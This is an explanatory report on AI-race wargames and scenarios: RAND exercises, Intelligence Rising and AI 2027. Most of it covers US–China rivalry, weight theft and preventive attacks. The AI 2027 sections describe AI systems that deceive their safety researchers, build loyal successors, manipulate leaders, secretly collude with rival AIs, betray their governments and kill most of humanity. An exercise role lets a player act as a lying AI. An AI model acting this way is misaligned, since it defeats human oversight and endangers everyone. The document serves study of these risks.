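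- If China had done it, participants said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should respond assertively and move first to head off Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
- If terrorists had done it, the United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
- If a rogue AI agent had done it, the two countries would have to cooperate at once to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

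Participants saw these options as mutually exclusive. A government can't easily rush forces towards Taiwan while asking Beijing for close technical cooperation.

In the second turn, a week later, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, so any player who had wanted to confront China would now need its help. Participants in all four runs said that international cooperation, including with China, was vital, and that having a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI before the crisis would have helped.

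The finding is relevant to sabotage of AI programmes, because the victim might suspect a foreign government, criminals, its own engineers or the AI system itself. Robot Insurgency suggests that American officials would give the President conflicting advice until someone worked out who was responsible. It also gives some idea of how they would react to a Chinese attack, though the attack in the scenario killed people and damaged infrastructure. Sabotage that only spoiled a training run might well provoke a milder response.

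Participants also worried that more attacks were coming, and said this uncertainty would push them towards aggressive and preventive action. Slow attribution would make this worse, because the government would be under the most pressure to act when it knew least about who was responsible.

Some responses, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret", made sense whoever the attacker was. Participants called for strengthening the cyberdefences of infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. In Two Moonshots, spending on American electricity and computing may have been a similar option for participants who couldn't tell whether the Chinese deadline was real, although anyone who thinks racing is itself dangerous would regret it.

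### Sullivan's exercise in the Situation Room

The US government has done something similar in private. In 2022, Sullivan started a process to plan for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials met in the White House Situation Room. Sullivan told Time that they came from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

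At the meetings, officials tried to anticipate what both the United States and China would do. Sullivan said this included "playing them against each other to see how the race might unfold". This is one important difference from Two Moonshots, in which all of China's moves are written into the scenario. It isn't clear whether a separate team played China, as in a wargame, or whether the same officials worked through both countries' moves. The details are classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercise ended.

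One assumption behind the exercise has since become public. In January 2026, in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, a reporter asked Sullivan whether his team had ever run a scenario in which private companies' interests won out over the government's. He replied that his team had assumed controls on chip exports to China would continue and had not considered that the United States might roll them back, which he said was perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part". By then the Trump administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, its second most powerful chip, in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds.

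He had reasons to assume continuity, since Biden's officials saw their policy as an extension of the first Trump administration's. But the officials were trying to foresee how a rivalry would develop over years, and they treated one of the most important American choices as fixed. The US government then changed it unexpectedly. Export controls limit how fast China can catch up, so an exercise that treats them as permanent will make China look more constrained than it may turn out to be.

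RAND's exercises rest on a similar assumption, since players take current conditions as given unless the scenario changes them. This is less of a problem in a scenario that covers only a year or so. Two Moonshots does at least include a company that asks the government for help, but no player takes the company's role. A real company might lobby Congress, threaten to move abroad or go to the press if the government refused.

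### Nobody plays China

Two Moonshots ends with the players' recommendation, although nearly everything they recommended depends on what China does next.

The participants could decide to seek an entente with China, but they could not discover whether Beijing would agree, what it would ask for in return, or whether it would use the talks to gain time. Action against China's programme could bring retaliation against American laboratories, or convince Chinese leaders that they had to finish sooner. Even a package of money and energy for American companies could look to Beijing like an American moonshot, and Chinese leaders who had announced a 12-month timeline might respond by taking more risks. The participants faced none of these responses, so they could recommend aggressive action without having to deal with the consequences during the exercise.

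RAND prepares both turns in advance, so the second turn does not depend on what players decide in the first. The American company makes its claim whether the players have just recommended talks with China or action against it. Players reconsider their earlier advice in light of new facts, but they do not see its consequences.

This gap is largest in the second turn, because the United States starts out fearing that China will get to AGI first, but by the end an American company says it is already there and China is the country watching a rival pull ahead. The theories of preventive attack and mutual sabotage are mostly about what a government does in that position. Two Moonshots ends at the point where Beijing would have to choose between catching up, negotiating and attacking.

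With few changes, RAND's format could simulate a meeting of Chinese leaders instead. Players would act as China's top leaders, read an intelligence report that an American company claims to have AGI and has asked Washington for support, and recommend a response. The main difficulty would be finding suitable players, because American analysts would be guessing how Chinese leaders reason, and former Chinese officials may be unwilling to take part or to speak freely.

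Leaving out an opposing team keeps the exercises short and easy to repeat. A second team would need its own briefings, and someone would have to decide what happens when the two teams' moves conflict. Smith and colleagues list several changes they may make to the series, such as letting players trace a cyberattack quickly or giving them ready-made plans to criticise, but none adds an opposing team. These changes would help identify which preparations are worth the money.

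*Red Kraken* describes a tabletop exercise that CSIS ran on 21 July 2026 for members of two US House committees. A bipartisan group played Washington, and a custom AI agent, also called Red Kraken, played Beijing. CSIS trained the agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began in the summer of 2027.

An AI opponent is always available and can answer every move, and training it on real operations ties its behaviour to what China has done. It may be a reasonable stand-in for China in a familiar kind of cyber campaign. But the record contains no case of China learning that an American company had built AGI, so in the situation at the end of Two Moonshots, the agent would have to extrapolate from operations that Chinese leaders approved when much less was at stake.

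## Repeated games in which players race, spy and fight

In Intelligence Rising, unlike in Two Moonshots, somebody plays China. An American team that wants an entente has to negotiate it with people who have their own plans and may already be stealing American research. The game also lasts several turns, so a team that gets away with something early can build on it later.

### How a game works

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge first ran an unstructured role play about AI strategy in July 2017. They gave it fixed rules at a workshop in 2019, moved it online during the pandemic and resumed in-person games in 2022, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

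Usually two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play companies, such as Alphabet or Microsoft on the American side and Tencent or Baidu on the Chinese side. Most sessions have 8 to 12 players. The designers tried adding other teams early on, but those that neither built advanced AI nor governed it directly had few useful moves and made little difference to the outcome. Taiwan, Europe and the remaining AI companies therefore usually appear only in the facilitator's narration.

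Each turn covers two years. A team gets two policy actions per turn, which can be almost anything the players can describe, from visas for researchers to a naval blockade. The limit forces teams to prioritize. An American team that uses one action on an election and the other on a trade dispute has none left for AI. Each team also divides its AI research capacity, a single figure that covers researchers, data and compute, among projects.

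Every team has four other resources: a budget, soft power (influence), hard power (military strength) and cyber power. Teams spend these on their actions and try to gain more. The facilitator judges how likely an action is to work and often rolls dice to decide the outcome. Some actions face extra hurdles. If the American team tries to nationalise an AI company, for example, the facilitator may require another roll to represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company.

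Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries depend on others. The tree has four levels and two lanes, one for language and understanding of the world, the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Teams also unlock commercial products, safety techniques and military tools such as autonomous cyber weapons. The top of the tree has two kinds of radically transformative AI. One is AGI, which here means a system that pursues goals as an agent, and the other is Comprehensive AI Services, a collection of more specialised systems that together can do as much.

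Some products bring "concerns", such as disinformation, which players can use actions to reduce. A global stability score starts at 7 out of 10 and can drop to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The designers made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, partly so that world politics would still look familiar at the end. They later found that the faster pace was closer to what happened.

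A team can win by building radically transformative AI safely or by getting far enough ahead in one form of power. In the game described below, a team won if it stayed three points ahead of everyone else for a full round in military strength, soft power, cyber power or budget. A team that deploys the most advanced AI must roll to determine whether the system is safe, and an unsafe system can make every team lose.

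### What a team can see of its rivals

Teams learn of one another's public moves once everyone has committed, but a team can keep a policy action or its research secret. Espionage may reveal a rival's hidden project, and the victim of a successful theft may not find out.

Hard power is easier to watch than cyber power because troops and ships tend to build up in public, while a team can expand its cyber forces in secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found cyber buildups more destabilising, and they think this may be why. Players also seemed to regard a cyberattack as a smaller breach of international norms than a military attack, which made it easier to choose.

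The game makes the threshold to AGI much clearer than it would be in reality, because all the players use the same list of discoveries. When a company openly researches the last step before AGI, its rivals know what that step is and what comes next. Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction argue that no such obvious threshold will exist. The game can't show whether a government would recognise a threshold, only what players do once they see a rival about to cross one.

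### The study of 43 games

Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran the 43 games, which totalled almost 200 hours of play. Their study with Alexander Saeri is a structured elicitation, an organised way of collecting what experts believe, and does not count outcomes. Each facilitator reread his notes and listed answers to three agreed questions, including one about recurring storylines and player behaviour. Saeri, who had not run any of the games, then led a session in which the three facilitators grouped and discussed their answers.

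The facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory. They also designed the game and decided whether players' moves worked. Their findings are best read as what three experienced referees came to expect, and the frequencies below are rough.

| What happened | How often, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A team stole model weights or algorithmic secrets | Among the most common events in all games |
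| The two states raced each other directly, usually after nationalising companies | A large minority of games |
| The runner-up attacked to stop the leader from getting the most advanced AI | "Quite a few games" |
| China invaded Taiwan and took over its leading chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or build the technology together | Few games, usually with at least one team cheating |
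| A team used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| A team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns | Never, though facilitators offered the choice in almost every game |

### Theft and the blocs behind it

Teams playing governments steal more than teams playing companies, but both do it. Early in a game, teams use cyber power to steal research or sabotage projects, and some use older methods, such as a Chinese team bribing employees of Western companies. These thefts may not matter much at first, but they matter a great deal near the end, when one bloc often leads in AI research and the other in cyber power. The research leaders can pool their cyber defences, but the dice may still favour the attacker.

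In the games, theft often made an attack more likely, although in theory it should make one less likely by closing the gap between rivals. A team that believed it was safely ahead would discover in the last turn or two that its rival had the same technology. Sometimes the two blocs then negotiated, and sometimes neither reacted and both deployed. But a late theft could also set off rapid escalation, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider failure to secure AI systems one of the most likely triggers of conventional or nuclear war late in a race.

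The blocs followed national lines. Players on the Chinese government and company teams often spent most of their turns planning together at one table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and nobody had told them to cooperate. The American government usually had to win over its companies with favours such as light regulation, and the companies went behind its back much more often than Chinese ones did. Midway through a game, the American side might set up a public-private partnership, in which the company often kept the final decision on deployment.

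The Chinese side was better coordinated in most games, and the facilitators think its ability to nationalise companies helped it develop AI safely. The referees created part of that advantage by making nationalisation harder for Washington than for Beijing. That is a reasonable judgement about the two political systems, but the games aren't independent evidence for it.

### When the runner-up attacks

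Attacks to stop a rival usually come in the endgame, once the lagging side learns, through open research or spying, that the leader is close to radically transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the example of China and Tencent launching a joint cyber operation to halt Alphabet's project or, failing that, to position themselves to steal the result. Players also launch military attacks.

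The facilitators think the runner-up feels justified because it expects to lose its independence. Without a treaty to protect other states after one deploys the technology, a rival's deployment looks like a threat to survival. This is the commitment problem again, and the facilitators ran into it when they considered a solution. They imagine China promising to let Western states build their own systems if it got there first, and ask what would stop it from breaking its word. They propose building technical safeguards into the AI systems and having inspectors verify them, but admit that this would require unprecedented cooperation on the most sensitive national security technology.

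China was more likely to attack when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. Besides fearing domination, a Chinese team in that position could believe that attacking would protect everyone, including Americans.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that military conflict never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres, reduced the supply of researchers and caused the loss of safety work that a successful deployment would have needed. It also gave the remaining players a reason to rush deployment. A team might still have preferred the risks of conflict to certain defeat, which would explain why players kept attacking.

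Running the games made the facilitators much more worried about a direct war over AI. It also made them more willing to accept a Chinese victory in the race, provided an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states, because they came to see that outcome as far better than a global catastrophe.

### Taiwan and the chip supply

Before the endgame, hard power rarely matters much. When it does, the cause is usually Taiwan or a naval blockade of China. In games where China seized the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company's factories, which make most of the world's advanced AI chips, Western companies lost significant ground. China sometimes gained ground too, if it could restart production.

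Even so, the facilitators describe Taiwan as important but not decisive. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI progress but did not stop it, because companies could still use the chips they had and buy from factories elsewhere. It also increased mistrust. In one of their examples, China blocks Taiwan's chip exports, the United States responds, and global stability falls even though the two sides contain the crisis.

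The games may understate the damage. They assumed that TSMC's new factories in Arizona would be working in 2026 or 2027, but the facilitators noted in their study that 2028 had become more likely and that the American plants would have much less capacity than the ones in Taiwan. The rules also originally combined compute with researchers and data, though the designers later added a separate mechanism for compute at a player's request.

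### Agreements that don't last

Players often try to negotiate once they reach the endgame. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that these talks usually fail under time pressure, and that hasty agreements often lead to cheating and then to cyber or military conflict in the last few minutes of the game.

Agreements made earlier have a better chance of succeeding, but the facilitator can secretly ask each party whether it is complying. How easily a team can cheat depends on how much effort the parties put into verification. At least one team usually cheats, and it tends to be one with a lot of research capacity. In a typical case, the Microsoft team signs a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until safety research is complete, then continues in secret.

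American elections are another weak point. They take place every two turns, and the facilitator decides them with a dice roll adjusted for conditions such as unemployment or foreign interference. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted existing agreements, while China behaved more consistently. In March 2025, Gruetzemacher told Axios that the real race is also very sensitive to changes of power in the United States, and that the outlook for responsible development was "really not looking good at the moment".

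This finding is less reliable than the ones about theft or late attacks, because it depends on how the players, mostly from Europe and North America, imagined each government. Many were less comfortable playing China than playing Western governments or companies. Even American citizens found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

Some games went well. In these, the teams usually built trust over several turns and sometimes decided to pause before AGI to check their systems. The facilitators think such pauses are probably less realistic than the rest of the game.

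### Several winners at once

Often more than one team reached radically transformative AI in the last turn. A common reason was that a team or the facilitator had made a basic breakthrough public, which let several companies reach it at the same time.

This removes the danger that one state will dominate the rest, but not the danger from the technology itself, because each team rolls separately for safety and a single failure prevents a good ending. If each system had an independent 80% chance of being safe, for example, the chance of a good ending would be 80% with one system, 64% with two and about 51% with three.

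A laggard that catches up can therefore improve its own position while making everyone's prospects worse. The effect would be smaller if the teams shared their safety research, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend sharing it even if some teams take advantage of others' work.

### One game, turn by turn

Gruetzemacher, who facilitated one online game, and its players each wrote an account of it. Two people played the United States, while China, Alphabet and Tencent had one player each. The accounts agree on most events, though not always on their timing.

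The China player had played before and wanted to teach colleagues who worried about AI safety to be careful about cooperating with ruthless actors. He therefore played China as unusually calculating. China started with five points of cyber power and the United States with four.

In the opening turns, China secretly invested large resources in cyber power. This was the first decision point, because a team that wanted a decisive cyber lead had to start early. China had unlucky dice rolls in the first two rounds, but the investment produced recurring benefits. Meanwhile, Alphabet developed products, earned money and attracted researchers.

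China then used its influence openly, saying that rapid American progress threatened world security and asking the United States and Alphabet to share intellectual property. Otherwise, it said, it would have to concentrate on improving its own AI. Alphabet spent a round rebuilding its budget, then later moved towards safety research and advertised itself as a responsible company.

The Americans now had to choose between extending their lead and seeking an agreement. They chose an agreement and spent about three turns (six years) working on it. Under the resulting Singapore Agreement, the United States would police Alphabet, China would police Tencent, and both sides would publish their safety research. During the talks, American and Chinese ships sank each other near Taiwan. The crisis ended quickly because the AI talks could not continue without peace, and China backed down.

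The agreement had no arbiter, and companies that nobody was playing could continue to improve their AI. In a revised draft, the China player also left out a line that committed China to not hacking others and to giving up a point of cyber power. The American player, rushing to sign before the round ended, didn't notice.

Late in the game, China was close to winning through cyber power alone. The Americans could accept defeat, try to get China to disarm, or break their own agreement. They agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into autonomous cyber weapons, which would have kept China from winning. One of the American players later called this his mistake, and thought he should have accepted another team's victory rather than a high risk that everyone would lose.

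Alphabet's player worried that an outside company would reach the most advanced AI first, and thought Alphabet had the most talent and had done the most safety work. So instead of researching cyber weapons, Alphabet researched human-level decision-making, which unlocked AGI. It did so openly because its player had not understood how secret moves worked. The Americans had already used both of their actions for the turn and had about two minutes to react. They did nothing, and the other players blamed them for the breach.

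China then had to choose between protest, a covert operation and an open attack. The player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks until Gruetzemacher told him that other countries would condone military force. China struck Alphabet's headquarters in California and used seven points of cyber power to damage its servers and block an American military response. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of research talent. The company tried to complete AGI anyway, but its roll failed.

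The Americans offered to submit to Chinese rule to avoid a catastrophe, but by then they had a populist Republican president, and the dice ruled it out. The United States instead attacked China with nuclear weapons, on a larger scale than the Chinese attack. This failed to remove China's cyber advantage, because China had already spread its cyber forces widely. China won and, with no rival left to hurry it, spent years checking the safety of its Comprehensive AI Services before deploying them successfully under a Chinese-led world government.

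### What turns competition into attack

China's attack in this game fits the descriptive claim behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that a major power will act to stop a rival from completing a bid for dominance. The other events support the theory less. Alphabet was not deterred, and the speed and force of China's response shocked the company's player. Companies outside the agreement had gone unpunished for earlier research, so he had no reason to expect a different response this time. China had never said which discovery it would treat as a cause for war. After the attack, the United States escalated.

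The breach of the agreement also made the attack easier, because China could claim to be enforcing rules the Americans had written, and potential US allies found that hard to dispute. An agreement without verification doesn't stop cheating, and it may be worse than none in one respect, because it gives the other side a justification for using force when the cheating is discovered.

The Americans broke the agreement because China appeared close to a permanent victory in cyber power, much as the Chinese attacked because Alphabet appeared close to one in AI. The rules encouraged this by giving teams several ways to win outright, and one of the Americans wished afterwards for a version with a shared victory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly rather than explicitly zero-sum.

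The end of the session probably matters too. In the repeated game by Abraham and colleagues, countries restrain themselves because cheating now would bring punishment later. Players who know they are in the last turn face no such punishment. This may explain some of the cheating and fighting in the closing minutes, and that behavior would tell us little about governments, which have to live with the consequences. But a government that expected AI to give its rival permanent control might also feel that it was in the last turn.

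Breakwater, a two-player RAND game from April 2026, covers investment, secrecy and attack when the timeline is uncertain. It resembles Root's model, but people make the choices. With only two players, it can't include a company team alongside two governments, so it can't reproduce what happened in the game above, where a company went further than its government had agreed to and China attacked both.

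In Intelligence Rising, the runner-up can often wait until it knows that a rival is about to finish, which is one reason attacks come so late. A player who didn't know how close the rival was would risk acting too late if it waited for proof, or starting a war over a programme that was years from success if it attacked early. An early attack would be clearly preventive, whereas China's attack on Alphabet came closer to pre-emption because everyone at the table knew what Alphabet could do next.

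## AI 2027 and the exercises behind it

In Intelligence Rising, all the players could see which discovery came next. In *AI 2027*, China's leaders rely on spies to learn this, and they lose their last spy a few months before the American project reaches superintelligence. The scenario follows both governments almost month by month, so readers can check what each one knew when it had to make a decision.

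### How the team wrote it

Five people at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland is a top competitive forecaster. They developed the scenario with Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging.

At each step, the team asked what would happen next. To answer, they drew on roughly 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 reviewers, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work. They found that running the exercises forced them to be much more concrete than people usually are on this subject.

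The team wrote AI 2027's two endings in different ways. They wrote the first, in which the United States keeps racing, without aiming for any particular outcome. For the second, they returned to October 2027 and looked for the most likely route from there to a future in which people stay in control. In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland say this was harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult position. The team recommends neither ending as a plan.

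The AI 2027 team trusts the early chapters more than the later ones. The account of 2025 and 2026 mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. In the scenario's 2027, the effects of AI speeding up AI research start to compound, which makes events much harder to predict. The team chose 2027 because they thought it was the most likely single year for AGI, although their median dates were somewhat later, and they have since revised their forecasts.

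AI 2027 uses fictional companies in place of real ones. OpenBrain leads in the United States, with its American competitors three to nine months behind, and DeepCent leads in China. The balance between the two changes each time a government has to make a decision.

| Date in the story | How far China trails | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months | China has about 12% of the world's AI compute |
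| February 2027 | China has just stolen the leading model | OpenBrain has twice DeepCent's compute |
| August 2027 | Two months | OpenBrain has 20% of world compute and DeepCent 10% |
| November 2027, race ending | Three months | OpenBrain puts an even stronger model to work |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | Roughly level | OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute |

### Mid-2026: China commits

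At the start of AI 2027, the General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party is suspicious of software companies and keen on manufacturing. By mid-2026, hawks in the party warn him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI. He knows that Chinese companies are short of chips and government support, and that DeepCent can't make up the difference on its own.

In AI 2027, China's leader decides to nationalise AI research instead of leaving the race to the companies. He first makes companies share what they know, then plans to merge the best researchers over the next year into a group led by DeepCent, with a new data centre at the Tianwan nuclear plant. Other party members discuss more extreme responses to the West's advantage in chips, including a blockade or invasion of Taiwan. At this stage, about half of China's AI compute goes to DeepCent's group. The rest is scattered among small sites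 or used for other work, such as choosing what people see on social networks.

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that China has computing power equivalent to 3 million H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), up from 1.5 million a year earlier. Chinese-made Huawei chips supply 800,000 of the increase, smuggled chips 450,000 and legal imports 250,000. More than half of the new supply is therefore beyond the reach of American export controls. Even if the controls had stopped every smuggled chip, China's stock would have grown by about 70%.

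China's intelligence agencies also have to decide when to steal OpenBrain's model weights, since they expect to succeed only once. Agent-1, the model available in 2026, would make Chinese research nearly 50% faster. Its successor, Agent-2, triples the speed of OpenBrain's research. If it did the same for China and the planners cared only about the final gain in speed, waiting would be the better choice as long as their chance of success stayed above a quarter of what it had been. Waiting would also mean losing some months of faster research, and in 2026 they can't be sure how good Agent-2 will be, but they decide to wait. Russia also wants the weights, but it waits too long and has too few spies in the right places.

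### February 2027: a theft and a failed reprisal

OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2 to the public. The people who know its full abilities include about 200 of the company's staff, about 50 US officials and several Chinese spies, so Beijing knows more about the model than the American public or most of Congress.

When OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the government, officials are most interested in its use for cyberwarfare. It is slightly worse than the best human hackers, but thousands of copies can work at once. The President receives a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation. His advisers from the technology industry argue that nationalisation would ruin a successful company, and he settles for stricter security requirements in OpenBrain's defence contract.

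China steals the weights before the new rules take effect. A monitoring system detects the theft, and the White House soon learns that a state was responsible. The President puts military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. But China has already moved 40% of its AI compute to Tianwan and cut the site off from outside networks, so the attacks do no serious immediate damage. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

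Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the laggard sabotages the leader to stop it from building a superintelligence. In AI 2027, China is the laggard and steals from the United States, which then sabotages China to punish the theft and slow it down now that it has nearly caught up. The United States doesn't need to believe that China is about to build a superintelligence before it acts. This sequence resembles Intelligence Rising, in which a theft that narrowed the gap often made conflict more likely.

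Even with the stolen model, DeepCent remains behind OpenBrain. It has half as much compute, spread over more chips that are worse on average and of several kinds, which makes them hard to use together. Engineering effort can solve much of this problem, and Agent-2 is good at engineering. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that within about a month the Chinese project uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs. DeepCent still progresses at only half of OpenBrain's pace in August, mainly because it has less compute.

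### August 2027: contingency plans

By August, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research, and the White House can no longer dismiss them as merely good assistants. Officials ask whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and whether a six-month lead in cyberwarfare would leave the other side defenceless. They also worry that AI systems could stop obeying anyone.

The government tightens chip export controls, makes OpenBrain restrict its internet connections further and wiretaps the company's employees. It also gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to Agent-3, the latest model, to win their goodwill before a possible conflict. If America's lead is in danger, the President could use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to hand other companies' data centres to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20%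 to 50%. The Pentagon also draws up a plan to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort. Diplomats consider an arms control treaty, but officials would rather extend America's lead.

In AI 2027, the wiretaps catch the last Chinese spy, who has already told Beijing how Agent-3 works and what OpenBrain plans for Agent-4. Chinese leaders therefore know that they are two months behind, but they must now guess how fast the gap is growing.

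In AI 2027, China has reason to expect the worst. AI makes algorithmic research 25 times faster at OpenBrain and 10 times faster at DeepCent than it would be with people alone. In two months OpenBrain makes more than four years' worth of ordinary algorithmic progress, which would take DeepCent five months. China therefore can't close a two-month gap at its present speed, although that gap would seem small at the pace of 2025.

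The Chinese doves want to try harder to steal the weights, perhaps by getting inside a data centre, while the hawks urge action against Taiwan. Beijing is also interested in a treaty, but American diplomats don't respond to its overtures. Both countries keep their options open in this chapter rather than make a dramatic choice, and their positions change while they wait.

By August the Tianwan site holds 60% of China's AI compute and draws 4 gigawatts. Centralising the compute makes it easier to defend against hackers but much easier to destroy with missiles. An American planner who had watched cyberattacks fail in February would probably consider missiles next, so successful cyberdefence may push a rival to escalate.

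### October 2027: the vote

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, a model better than any person at AI research. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that the model is deceiving them and want to stop using it. A whistleblower gives their memo to the New York Times, and the public is furious. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join the call. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders to run OpenBrain.

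The committee knows that the evidence against Agent-4 is worrying but inconclusive, and that DeepCent is two months behind. Members who want to continue argue that slowing down would lose the lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme to them.

The story splits at this vote. The committee votes 6–4 to continue in one version and 6–4 to slow down in the other, so two members changing their minds would switch the ending. Nothing China does at that moment affects the result. China influences the story mainly by giving American officials a reason to hurry.

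### If America races on

Agent-4 keeps working against its makers and designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to it. By November DeepCent is three months behind and the General Secretary is desperate for a mutual slowdown. He understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have made him afraid of the technology itself. He offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause development, and most of the American public wants talks. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that he shouldn't stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

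This negotiation is the scenario's clearest test of the bargaining argument. The laggard offers large concessions because it expects to lose everything, but the leader refuses because it expects to be even stronger in a few months. Neither side can see that Agent-5 is the main danger to both.

The United States and China then expand their industry and arms in 2028. Agent-5 tells American commanders that China is developing frightening drones and missiles and preparing for an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, and Chinese AI systems give Beijing the same kind of warning. Both countries set up special economic zones where AI plans the work and normal regulations don't apply. By the end of the year the American zones produce a million robots a month, and most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. AI 2027 estimates that a self-reliant economy of this kind would double in size in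 about a year, compared with roughly twenty years for today's world economy. The estimate starts from the observation that a modern car factory already produces about its own weight in cars in less than a year.

The weapons include interceptors for long-range missiles and insect-sized drones that poison soldiers. Kokotajlo and Lifland also list undersea drones, perhaps a few thousand, that find nuclear submarines and follow them, ready to attack together. These drones would remove one of Fearon's main reasons for thinking that AGI couldn't disarm a nuclear power. They would still have to find every submarine, and an enemy that noticed them would have time to react. But a government that merely feared such a system could feel strong pressure to act early.

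In 2029 the two countries agree to stop their buildup. Each will replace its AI with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, that is supposed to want both nations to flourish. The real agreement is between the two AI systems, which don't want to fight each other and care about neither country. Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

### If America slows down

If the committee votes to slow down instead, OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. It replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, a system that people can monitor, which speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. OpenBrain loses its lead because of the slowdown. To restore it, the President uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

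At this point in AI 2027, the US has a model no better than China's but five times the compute. AI does the research on both sides, so clever Chinese researchers can no longer make up for having fewer chips. American cyberattacks, and the precautions they force on DeepCent, slow the Chinese project by about 25%. Chinese leaders want a mutual slowdown and consider going to war if they can't get one.

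Diplomats debate five options: doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging both programmes into one international project, and setting up an inspection agency. A pause would be fairly simple to verify, because inspectors could see whether both countries had switched off their chips. One side might hide a site with 5% of its former compute, but its research would then run at roughly 5% of its old speed. Switching off the chips would be enormously expensive, though. Engineers on both sides think a cheaper scheme could work, in which chips stay on and carry tamper-resistant monitoring devices.

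The governments do nothing, because neither wants to appear to give in and neither is convinced that the devices would catch the other cheating. The United States then tightens export controls again. This failure is more informative than the refusal in the race ending, since it happens even though both sides are equally capable, both have experts who expect verification to work, and one is threatening war.

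In February 2028 the American AI, now better than top experts at nearly every intellectual task, gives the President three strategies. He can hold the technology back and let China overtake the United States, race hard and risk a war that might go nuclear, or make a deal. American sabotage is slowing the Chinese project by 40%, and China is making vague threats of war. The President chooses to race. He hopes China won't fight, and expects that if it does, he can make a deal before anyone uses nuclear weapons.

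Both countries start a rapid industrial buildup like the one in the race ending. OpenBrain, worth $10 trillion, begins converting car factories to make robots, and the team calculates that a tenth of American car plants might make 100,000 a month. Most of the new robots build things, but the Pentagon gets priority access to them.

A summit in June fails. American diplomats tell the Chinese delegation that its AI is probably deceiving it, and ask for access to the weights to prove this. The Chinese suspect a trick and agree only to run American-designed tests on their own computers, but their AI is in charge of security there, and the tests find nothing wrong.

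The breakthrough comes in July, when the Chinese AI secretly offers to betray its government. The two AIs negotiate a public treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want, and a private one that divides the resources of space. Both countries will gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, which enforces the treaty. They do this at the same rate, so neither gains by backing out halfway. Once most chips on each side run the new AI, a government that wanted to attack would first have to overcome its own infrastructure.

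This is an ingenious answer to the commitment problem, because the promise no longer depends on what the stronger party wants later, but it requires a technology nobody has. Before the two governments have superintelligent systems to design that technology, they reject every treaty that human negotiators propose.

The public treaty doesn't protect the Chinese leadership either. Around 2030, China's AI systems sabotage the government's attempt to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup leads to elections and a world government under obvious American control. In the race ending, the General Secretary fears this outcome when he begs for a pause. A Chinese official who read both endings might reasonably conclude that losing the race meant losing power even if the Americans were cautious and signed a treaty, which would be an argument for acting early.

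### The exercise with an AI player

The AI Futures Project still runs games of this kind. It calls them tabletop exercises, but they are wargames, like Intelligence Rising. The roles include the American and Chinese governments, the leading AI companies, Europe and the AI safety community. One person plays the AI and draws its goals from a set that includes harmful goals, harmless ones and mixtures of the two.

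RAND's exercises and Intelligence Rising have no AI player. Intelligence Rising uses a dice roll to determine whether a new system is safe. In the AI 2027 exercises, the AI player can lie, flatter or make alliances on the system's behalf, and can exploit the rivalry between the governments, much as Agent-5 does in the race ending.

Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, played in two of these games. In the first, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the organisers expect a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

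In the second, called "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It regarded both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. The other players acted as they would expect their real counterparts to act, and the AI won easily.

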